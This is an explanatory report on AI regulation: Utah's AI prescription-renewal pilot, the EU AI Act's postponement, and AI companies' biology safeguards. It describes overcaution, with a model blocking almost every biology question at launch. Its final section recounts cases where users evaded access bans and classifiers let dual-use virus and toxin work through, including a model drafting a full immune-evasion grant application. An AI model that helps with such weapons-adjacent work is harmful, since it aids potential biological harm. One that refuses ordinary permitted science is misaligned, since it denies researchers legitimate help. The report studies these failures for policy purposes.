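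| Patients with no serious harm | Highest compatible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or about 1 in 400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Doctronic would therefore need about 30,000 patients without a serious injury to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. The original plan allowed it to reach phase 3 after 1,250.

Even these figures overstate what the trial can show about the AI's safety. In phase 1 a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so a clean record would show only that the AI and the physician are safe together. Only phase 2, with 1,000 patients, tests what happens when the AI acts first, and a clean record there would be compatible with harm to about 1 in 330 patients. The calculation also assumes that someone notices every injury. Doctronic has to report harm it learns of, but a patient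 who bleeds after taking a blood thinner will go to a hospital, which may never contact the company.

Sampling in phase 3 would be a slow way to find rare mistakes. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and made a dangerous mistake in one of them, reviewers who checked 10% would come across such a mistake about once every ten months. In a year there would be about 12 mistakes and a 30% chance that the reviewers saw none of them. At this pace, following 30,000 patients would take two and a half years, and reviewing 30,000 cases through the sample would take 25 years.

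Testing the AI on invented patients whose cases contain a known hazard would be quicker. One patient might take apixaban and mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. Another might have started a drug that interacts with apixaban. A company could run thousands of these cases in a day without endangering anyone. It would learn how often the AI misses hazards the testers thought of, but not how well the AI handles what real patients forget or misunderstand.

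A standard of 1 in 10,000 may also be too strict. Doctors make mistakes with renewals too, and people who run out of medicine can die. The state cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30% of all nonadherence to difficulty in getting a prescription. Both numbers are rough, and the company has an interest in large ones. A trial that randomly offered AI renewals to half of a group of patients, then compared missed doses and hospital admissions between the two halves, would measure both benefits and harms, but Utah's pilot has no such comparison group.

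### Whether doctors catch the mistakes

Phase 1 is safe only if the reviewing physicians notice errors, and Dratsch's experiment with radiologists is one reason to doubt that they always will. Over-reliance, or automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough.

People also get worse at finding errors as the errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment led by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, volunteers looked for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Checking prescriptions is a different task, but the result suggests that a doctor checking an AI system that is nearly always right may miss many of its errors.

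Utah's reviewers asked for more information in 9% of the cases that the AI recommended renewing, so they weren't approving everything automatically. But this doesn't show how many real hazards they missed. The state could test this by slipping invented dangerous cases into the reviewers' work. Airports already test luggage screeners in a similar way, using software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images.

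Frequent false alarms can also weaken human review. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the drug-safety warnings on their computers, often because the warnings were irrelevant. Utah's AI office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, in the results sheet quoted by ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. That is reasonable while about two-thirds of referrals are justified, but if that share fell much lower, physicians might start to approve them without careful review.

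Doctors may also lose skills that they stop using. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients, compared with 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

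This drop could mean that the doctors had come to rely on the software to direct their attention. However, the study was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also did far more colonoscopies after AI arrived (1,382 compared with 795, including those done with AI), so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The study is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it is weak evidence about how much skill they lose. It's also unclear whether the same would happen with prescriptions, which depend less on a trained eye.

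### The medical board's demand

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. Without these checks, patients can stay on outdated treatment for years.

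The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Officials also reminded the board that its role was advisory and objected that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

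The state was probably right not to suspend phase 1, since few patients were at risk while physicians approved every renewal. But the objection to the later phases remains. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned the following month that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". In June the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

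The board was also right that the state should have consulted it first. Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and promised to share results with it. But the board's letter described how renewals should be done. In practice, busy clinics often approve them in batches without contacting the patient, so the AI's questions may be more thorough than what some patients get now.

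In response to the criticism, the state and the board set up a joint working group, which now discusses new proposals. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a headache treatment, and flecainide, which suppresses irregular heartbeats. Flecainide was one of the two drugs in the 1980s trial in which treated patients died more often than those on placebo. Doctors still prescribe it to carefully chosen patients, but it was a surprising choice for routine renewals, and the experts who reviewed the list before launch had not excluded it.

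### Access to health records

Critics also objected that the AI could renew a drug without seeing the patient's health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has been getting, but it may not show that a blood test showed failing kidneys, that the patient is pregnant, or that a hospital told them last week to stop taking the drug.

In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, officials considered three options:

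- Doctronic could renew a drug only if it obtained the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment with one of its clinicians.
- Doctronic would recommend one of these steps by the second visit and record the reasons of patients who declined, but they could still get a renewal.
- Nothing would change.

The office chose the second option. It pointed out that emergency doctors, telehealth services and pharmacists often supply drugs without a full record, and that a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency 30-day refill without reaching the prescriber. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, which means many might have no useful record to retrieve.

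The comparison with other services is weaker than it looks, as the memo partly concedes. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Past test results also matter most in long-term treatment. The point about people without a doctor is not decisive either, because under the first option they could have had the free appointment instead. The strict rule would mainly have excluded people who declined both.

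The office also argued that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memo proposes requiring laboratory results on file for four drugs that were on the list: apixaban, two other anti-clotting drugs, and the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone. The proposal would also require the AI to ask about bleeding before each renewal of an anti-clotting drug and refer any patient who answers yes to a physician. Setting strict requirements only for the riskiest drugs seems better than applying one rule to all 192, although it would have been better to decide this before launch.

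Officials also found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which claimed that the company could not be liable for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. It now bars companies in the pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. They must also carry insurance for AI errors or set aside their own money. Health-law professor Michelle Mello notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet settled who is liable when medical AI causes harm, mostly because few such cases have reached them.

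### From renewals to first prescriptions

Mello considers most of the drugs low risk, and in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) she calls the pilot's safeguards meaningful. But she warns that approving AI for one limited use soon leads to a much larger role than anyone first intended. The state lists her as a member of its advisory group on healthcare AI.

Utah approved Legion's psychiatric renewals within months of Doctronic's launch, and three more pilots by October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the most ambitious of the three, in which Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face and issues initial prescriptions for acne treatment. August AI will renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise programmes for women, but neither pilot had begun by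 early October. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three new pilots could eventually operate without human review.

Nolla's agreement is stricter than Doctronic's. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, they review prescriptions daily after the app has issued them, and later they check a sample each week. Before the state lets the app prescribe by itself, the app must also agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and must never have failed to stop when it should have. It can choose only from approved creams and gels, and it must turn away children, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

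Starting a healthy adult on an acne cream is probably safer than renewing a blood thinner for another 90 days, so the state is right to consider the drug as well as whether the prescription is new or a renewal. Even if none of 600 patients had a serious injury, that would only rule out a serious injury rate above about 1 in 200.

Under the newer rules, a company has to report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. This conditional commitment is a good rule because nobody has to argue for suspension while patients are at risk, but it only works if the company hears about the injury.

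The state's ability to supervise pilots may limit how many it can run. Officials asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals, many times the number of pilots already running. New applicants will also need approval from outside evaluators, which should help if those evaluators are free to reject companies that may be paying them.

### Other sandboxes

Texas, Arizona and Delaware have sandbox laws too, and a bill from Senator Ted Cruz would let AI developers avoid some federal rules for up to ten years, according to Hooper Lundy. After ten years under a waiver, a company would have many customers and employees, and legislators would find it difficult to bring the old rules back even if the test produced poor results.

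Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, took a more cautious approach with its AI Airlock, which opened in 2024. Companies work with the regulator and health-service experts to find out what evidence a difficult product would need, but they get no exemption from medical-device law and no faster route to market. The first group of five products included a tool that answers clinicians' questions from official guidelines, which let the regulator study how to reduce invented answers, and a system that monitors hospital AI for declining accuracy. Much of this work can use simulations or past records, with little risk to patients. The Airlock is a better way to learn how to test a product, but it can't show whether people in rural Utah would take their medicine more regularly if they could renew it at midnight. It would make sense, particularly for drugs that can kill, to run a test like the Airlock's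 before a trial like Utah's.

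## The European Union's AI Act: a broad law passed early and then postponed

Whereas Utah waived a few rules for one company at a time, the European Union passed a single law in 2024 covering AI in hiring, policing, medicine and much else. Its main duties were due to start years later, and most of them still haven't started. In July 2026, six days before the first of these would have applied, an amending law postponed them.

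### How the Act sorts AI by risk

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. As European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains, the proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks. The Act bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Companies can sell high-risk systems only if they meet a long list of requirements. For limited-risk systems, companies mainly have to disclose what the system is, for example by telling chatbot users that they are talking to a machine. The Act adds no new duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

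A system's category depends mostly on its purpose. The Act lists some uses as high-risk, including hiring, setting health insurance premiums and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. It also treats AI as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU product laws.

Most medical AI is high-risk for that second reason. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, on a scale from I to III. Devices in these classes need approval from a notified body, a government-authorised testing organisation. This makes tumour-detection software high-risk but excludes step-counting apps.

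The main requirements for high-risk systems are:

- Risk management: the maker identifies foreseeable dangers, including misuse, and keeps reducing them throughout the product's life.
- Data quality: the training and test data have to represent the people and places the system is meant for.
- Logging: the system automatically records what it does, so that someone can later reconstruct a failure.
- Human oversight: the people in charge can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it.
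- Assessment before sale: for most medical AI, a notified body does this.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

The oversight rule names automation bias and requires makers to help users stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, because the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment presumably knew that software makes mistakes. A requirement to test the radiologist and the software together would protect patients better.

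### One product under two laws

Suppose a company makes software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. Once the high-risk duties apply, it will have to follow both laws:

| Stage | Medical Device Regulation | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Class IIa or higher, so a notified body has to assess it | High-risk, because it needs that assessment |
| Evidence | Clinical data showing that the software finds tumours well enough to help patients | Proof that the training and test scans represent the intended patients and equipment |
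| Design | Control of known risks, and clear instructions | Automatic logs, and a way for radiologists to question and override a result |
| Approval | A notified body reviews the product and the company's quality system | The same procedure also covers the AI requirements |
| Use | The hospital follows the instructions | The hospital assigns trained people to oversee the software and keeps its logs for at least six months |

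The company can combine most of the paperwork. If its software keeps learning after sale, changes don't require a new assessment as long as the company specified them in advance and the notified body assessed them. This is similar to the FDA's predetermined change control plans, although the two systems developed separately.

### AI built only for research

The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into use solely for scientific research, along with their output. It also exempts work on new AI products before they go on sale or into use, but not tests in real-world conditions.

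The research exemption depends on why someone built the system. A university's program for predicting the shapes of proteins qualifies, but a commercial chatbot built for general use doesn't, even if a biologist uses it only for research. If a hospital starts diagnosing patients with an exempt research tool, the exemption no longer applies because the tool has a new purpose.

There are good reasons for this exemption. Research groups change their software constantly, and their results usually face other checks before they affect anyone. For example, a program that only proposes drug molecules would probably be exempt, but a bad molecule should still fail in trials.

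The exemption is harder to defend where no such check follows. If a laboratory built an AI agent solely for research, the Act wouldn't require the laboratory to log the agent's actions or make sure a person could stop it during a dangerous experiment. Biosafety and workplace laws would still apply, but they were mostly written with human researchers in mind.

Many such agents run on a general-purpose model, and the Act still regulates that model's developer. The developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of the largest models must also test them for serious risks, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more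 than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

These duties leave two gaps that matter for science. A model trained only on genetic data may not count as general-purpose, so if its makers built it solely for research, they may have no duties under the Act. The duties also generally apply only to models put on the EU market, so a company that keeps its most capable model for its own research may have very few.

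### What the drafters missed

None of the duties on general-purpose models were in the 2021 proposal. The law sorts AI by purpose, so a model that can write a poem, rank job applicants and interpret a blood test has no obvious place in it.

National governments had noticed the problem before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Their joint position, adopted a week later, would have let the Commission work out how to apply the high-risk rules to general-purpose AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed direct duties for the developers of foundation models. France, Germany and Italy argued that autumn for codes of conduct instead, but the final agreement in December kept binding duties.

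The drafters therefore failed to plan for the most important AI products of the decade, which reached the public only 19 months after their proposal. They had some warning, because developers could already use GPT-3 in 2020. The EU was able to add the missing rules largely because it was slow and had not finished the law when ChatGPT appeared. The early draft still helped, because Parliament could add a chapter to an existing bill in a few months, which is much easier than starting a new one.

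China finished its rules sooner than the EU but had to supplement them almost at once. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, recounts that the country's internet regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", including labels for synthetic content, five days before ChatGPT came out. The regulator published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and the final measures took effect that August. The final version dropped a demand that developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data, and it exempted research and other uses not offered to the public. The 2023 measures rely on the deep synthesis rules for labelling, so Neuillé goes too far in calling those rules obsolete. China could move this quickly because a regulator can issue such measures without a legislative vote, which makes mistakes easier to fix but gives opponents fewer chances to prevent them.

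### The Digital Omnibus

The law that postponed the high-risk duties is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it came into force on July 27, 2026. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the old and new dates for high-risk AI:

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and insurance pricing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
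| Regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Standards matter because the Act uses general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Standards turn these terms into tests that companies can run, and the law presumes that a company that passes them has complied. The European standards organisations were supposed to deliver the standards in 2025 but didn't. Many governments were also slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies and approve notified bodies. According to the Omnibus, keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than was justified.

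This is a fair reason to wait, since companies can't meet standards that haven't been written. But the EU and its member governments caused much of the delay themselves. The standards organisations, where industry experts do much of the drafting, caused most of the rest.

The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have started the duties a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead. Arnold & Porter's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) welcomes the certainty this gives companies, but the Act has already failed once by setting a date and assuming that the preparations would be finished by then. The Commission's version would at least have let the duties start before the final deadline if the preparations were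 finished early.

The delay also has a permanent effect, because the Act doesn't apply to a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers every unit of the same model, including units sold afterwards. If the company with the tumour software sells its first copy in July 2028, it can keep selling that version for years without meeting the AI requirements, which it would have had to meet under the original dates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but it is unclear how many public hospitals this would cover.

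A company that redesigns its software to fix a weakness might lose the exemption, which could discourage improvements. Giving every existing medical product a few years to comply would be safer.

Critics attacked the Omnibus from both sides. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus delays the law without fixing it, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real". Consumer and health groups worried more about losing the duties altogether, and objected most strongly over medical devices.

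### The dispute over medical devices

The Act works alongside other product laws, which an annex lists in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but apply to those in Section B only if the Commission writes them into the product's own rules, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains. Medical devices started in Section A, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to Section B as part of a separate reform of device law.

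Manufacturers supported the move. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already prove it works and monitor it after sale, so the trade association thinks a second procedure would add cost without making patients safer. Baker McKenzie's *Medical device AI in limbo* (2026) goes further and says medical devices should never have been in the Act.

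In March 2026 Parliament voted to move devices and the other Section A products to Section B through the Omnibus itself, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026). Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned before the vote that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk duties. The national governments wanted to keep both sets of rules, and MedTech Europe acknowledges that the governments' position won.

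Medical devices therefore stayed in Section A, and the Omnibus moved only machinery out. But the Commission now has until August 2, 2027 to specify which AI Act duties companies can skip because device law, or another Section A law, already gives equal protection. The Omnibus also lets device makers test high-risk AI in real-world conditions before selling it, with safeguards.

This compromise seems better than either side's first choice. The manufacturers are right that both laws require risk management, quality systems and monitoring, and a company gains nothing by proving the same thing twice. But device law has much less on whether training data represent the patients, or on how to stop doctors relying too heavily on a machine. Unrepresentative data and overreliance are two of the main ways medical AI fails, so it makes sense to keep explicit rules on them.

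The dispute continues because the proposal to reform device law is still pending. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's version largely keeps what the Commission proposed. In July 2026 a joint letter, BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI embedded medical devices* (2026), called the planned move "an unacceptable rollback". Germany's testing industry gave a similar warning in TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), though the industry has an interest in more testing.

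The EU could make the move less risky by following its approach to machinery. The Commission has to write the AI requirements into the machinery rules, and those requirements have to apply by August 2028. For medical devices, the Commission would only have to take the requirements into account when it writes further rules, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. It would have no deadline for writing those rules, so it might never do so.

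### Failure or correction

The Omnibus shows that the EU can correct an early law. It became law eight months after it was proposed, and some of its changes responded to real events. For example, the EU banned apps that make fake nude images of real people after such apps had spread widely.

The delay is a weaker correction than NIH's relaxation of its gene-splicing rules, which came after researchers had worked under them for years. The EU postponed the act's high-risk duties before any company had to meet them, so it learned how hard it was to prepare for the law but almost nothing about whether the law makes AI safer.

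The duties on general-purpose models started on time, although the drafters hadn't foreseen them. They began in August 2025, the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later, and the Omnibus changed neither date. These duties apply to far fewer companies than the high-risk duties do, and one EU office supervises them with the help of a code of practice that took about a year to write. The high-risk duties need standards, notified bodies and authorities in 27 countries. A law with that design would probably have been late whenever the EU passed it, so the delay is better evidence against complicated preparations than against acting early.

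Patients probably lose less from the delay than some others, because the medical device rules still apply. Someone whose insurer sets premiums with AI can rely on data-protection and discrimination law, but has no comparable safety check before the system goes into use. The delay also penalises companies that prepared for the original dates, since they spent money earlier than competitors who waited, and it may lead more companies to wait next time.

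In November 2026, the EU's scientific and ethics advisers warned against weakening existing law and said regulation should keep pace with AI. Their statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, also suggests letting low-risk uses advance faster while requiring stronger testing for uses that are hard to reverse. The EU can do this only if the supporting work is finished on time. The Commission must publish guidance on combining the Act with product laws by August 1, 2027, and decide on the overlapping duties by August 2. If it misses those dates, device makers will have good reason to expect another postponement.

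## Restricting what AI models will do in biology

Anthropic and OpenAI tied their biology safeguards to what a model can do, rather than to calendar dates like those the EU set for its main AI duties and then had to move. Each company promised stronger protections once a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025, each put those protections in place before it was sure that any of its models had reached that point.

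Much of biology is dual-use research, which means its results can be used for both good and harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who asks an AI model how such a venom works may want to make a medicine or a poison, and the wording of the question often won't show which.

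### Promises that depend on a test

A conditional commitment starts with a capability threshold, a defined level of ability that requires stronger safeguards. The company tests each new model before release and, if the model reaches the threshold, applies safeguards it has already prepared.

Anthropic's first biological threshold, as quoted in *CB Threat Models*, concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. A model crosses it if it can significantly help them make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Testing this directly would mean asking volunteers to build a weapon, so companies use substitutes such as exam questions, written plans and harmless laboratory work. They then have to judge how much help counts as "significant".

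Such substitutes could easily miss a dangerous ability, so Anthropic's policy puts the burden on the company to show that a model is weak. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must apply the stronger safeguards unless it has established that the model is far enough below the threshold.

Early in 2025, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger safeguards. It began preparing them anyway because it expected that a later model might need them (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). When it released Claude Opus 4 that May, it switched them on without having determined whether the model needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model didn't.

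OpenAI did much the same in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks by itself, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which required stronger safeguards under its policy. It did this without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

By April 2026 Anthropic judged that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed the threshold. By then it had spent nearly a year running its safeguards on models that may not have needed them, which is a much better time to find faults than when the safeguards are needed. The EU's high-risk duties had no such preparation. But a company has an easier job than the EU, because it sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and doesn't have to wait for 27 governments; it can also change what it promised.

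### What the safeguards consist of

Refusal is the oldest layer, and Anthropic was already training its models to turn down requests for help with weapons before May 2025.

The main addition that month was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read the user's messages and the model's answers and intervene when they detect dangerous content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. They were meant to stop long, detailed help with making a weapon, not single facts that anyone could look up. Anthropic also runs slower checks on conversations afterwards. It pays outsiders who report weaknesses and uses their reports to train better classifiers.

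Other safeguards depend on who the user is. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that users of its Fable models must by default let the company keep their conversations for 30 days for safety monitoring. A month of questions about a virus from one account may look suspicious even if a single question looks innocent. Trusted access goes further, because the company vets users in advance. Anthropic already exempted some users from its classifiers in 2025.

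These safeguards would be useless if someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and ran it without the classifiers. Anthropic therefore added more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a file as large as the weights unnoticed.

Combining layers follows the same reasoning as NIH's two kinds of containment. However, refusals and classifiers are less independent than a safety cabinet and a weakened bacterium, because both rely on the same text. If a harmful request looks exactly like legitimate research, both will probably let it through. Checks on the user can also fail, but for different reasons.

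### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable passed questions on some topics to a weaker model, and only a small group of organisations could use Mythos. Anthropic admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

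That average is a poor guide to biologists' experience, because most people use the model for something else. At first, Fable 5 blocked almost every biology question. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned of the rerouting. Anthropic replied that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

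In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology questions from Fable to the weaker model. Patients could ask about laboratory results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules remained blocked, which made Fable unusable for professional drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says biologists and chemists would have to keep using its Opus models while the company set up an access programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants.

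Anthropic kept the same arrangement in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026). Fable 5.2 is generally available, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic had recently expanded.

The restrictions seem to hinder other scientists very little. On a test of multi-step research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's comparison includes a protein design score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2.

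OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a separate model for life scientists, specialised in chemistry, protein engineering and genomics. OpenAI first offered it in April to approved business customers in the United States. Early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Since September 11, eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply for access.

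OpenAI vets the organisation as well as the person. Its *Request access* form asks applicants to show that their research has a clear public benefit, that they have procedures for reporting misconduct and preventing misuse by insiders, and that one named person is accountable for safety. They must also limit the model to staff with an approved need for it. The person who submits the form then has their government ID checked.

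A second OpenAI scheme gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its ordinary services. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that these users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but that the models still block anything associated with making weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a third scheme, for vetted developers and government partners working on defences against biological threats.

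### Whether models help novices

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial assigned 153 novices to use either large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, or the internet alone. They attempted practical tasks modelled on producing a virus from genetic material. Before the trial began, the researchers chose success in three core tasks as the main outcome: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

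| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who stayed for the whole study | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The first row shows no sign that AI helped, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. A rough calculation suggests that a trial of this size would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI had tripled the success rate, to around 20%.

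The result in the second row is statistically significant, but it leaves out the people who dropped out. The researchers also tested several tasks separately, so one of them might look significant by chance. When they counted everyone, the AI group's advantage in growing cells was smaller and could have been due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The results suggest that the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little with some steps but did not make them competent virologists.

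The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times higher for novices with AI than for those without it. The share of correct answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%. In one test, the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, and the AI group did no better than the other. The researchers suspect that AI usually helped by finding the right literature.

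The two studies are compatible. A beginner can learn from a model which step comes next but still has to carry it out, and may not notice or be able to describe what has gone wrong. Members of the public had a similar problem with medical chatbots, which performed far better alone than when people used them.

Both studies came out in February 2026, and Anthropic has since reported stronger effects in people with more training. In tests it published with Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates planned difficult virology work on paper. Those with AI earned 64% of the marks, against 37% for those with only the internet, though graders found no plan fully workable. These biologists matter more than novices for judging the danger because they already have the laboratory skills the novices lacked. A laboratory trial with experienced biologists would be far more informative than another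 written test, but no one seems to have published one.

Anthropic has described the newest evidence inconsistently. In August 2026 it said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could provide "significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning help that the person could not find elsewhere. A month later it said only that the evidence on current models could no longer rule out meaningful help to a skilled user, and that it had strengthened its safeguards as a precaution. Either version justifies stronger safeguards than the 2025 models needed, but the difference matters when deciding how much legitimate research to block.

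### Five cases from September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence from its own platform. The users had evaded Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries, and none of the cases involved Fable or Mythos.

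| Research | Possible benefit | What Anthropic's classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application to study changes that make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | Better vaccines and treatments | Blocked the requests |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Earlier recognition of dangerous natural strains | Confined the work to two of the weakest models |
| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Ways to weaken the viruses | Let it through |
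| A catalogue of animal venoms, with software to optimise them | Painkillers and antidepressants | Largely let it through |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | New medicines | Largely let it through |

Anthropic's classifiers intervened effectively in only two of the five cases, though some headlines, including the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, misleadingly suggested that the safeguards worked. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Opus 5 now also answers the biology questions that Fable 5.2 refuses.

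Anthropic says the orthopoxvirus application got through because the research was dual-use and explicitly focused on weakening the virus. The venom and toxin projects went largely unblocked because Anthropic built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were experts working on new compounds. Blocking such work would also block much ordinary medicine. Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, since a classifier can't reliably detect a specialist's intent.

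In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical, because the models were too weak for expert biology. Banning accounts is evidently a weak safeguard against an organised customer, since in the chikungunya case the people running the service that the researchers used regained access within days. They sent another company's model the requests that Claude would have refused, and Claude later helped to edit the researchers' written results.

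### Weapons research or ordinary science

Anthropic does not say that these scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries to protect them. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want American AI for dual-use work, and says they are not evidence of an imminent threat. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

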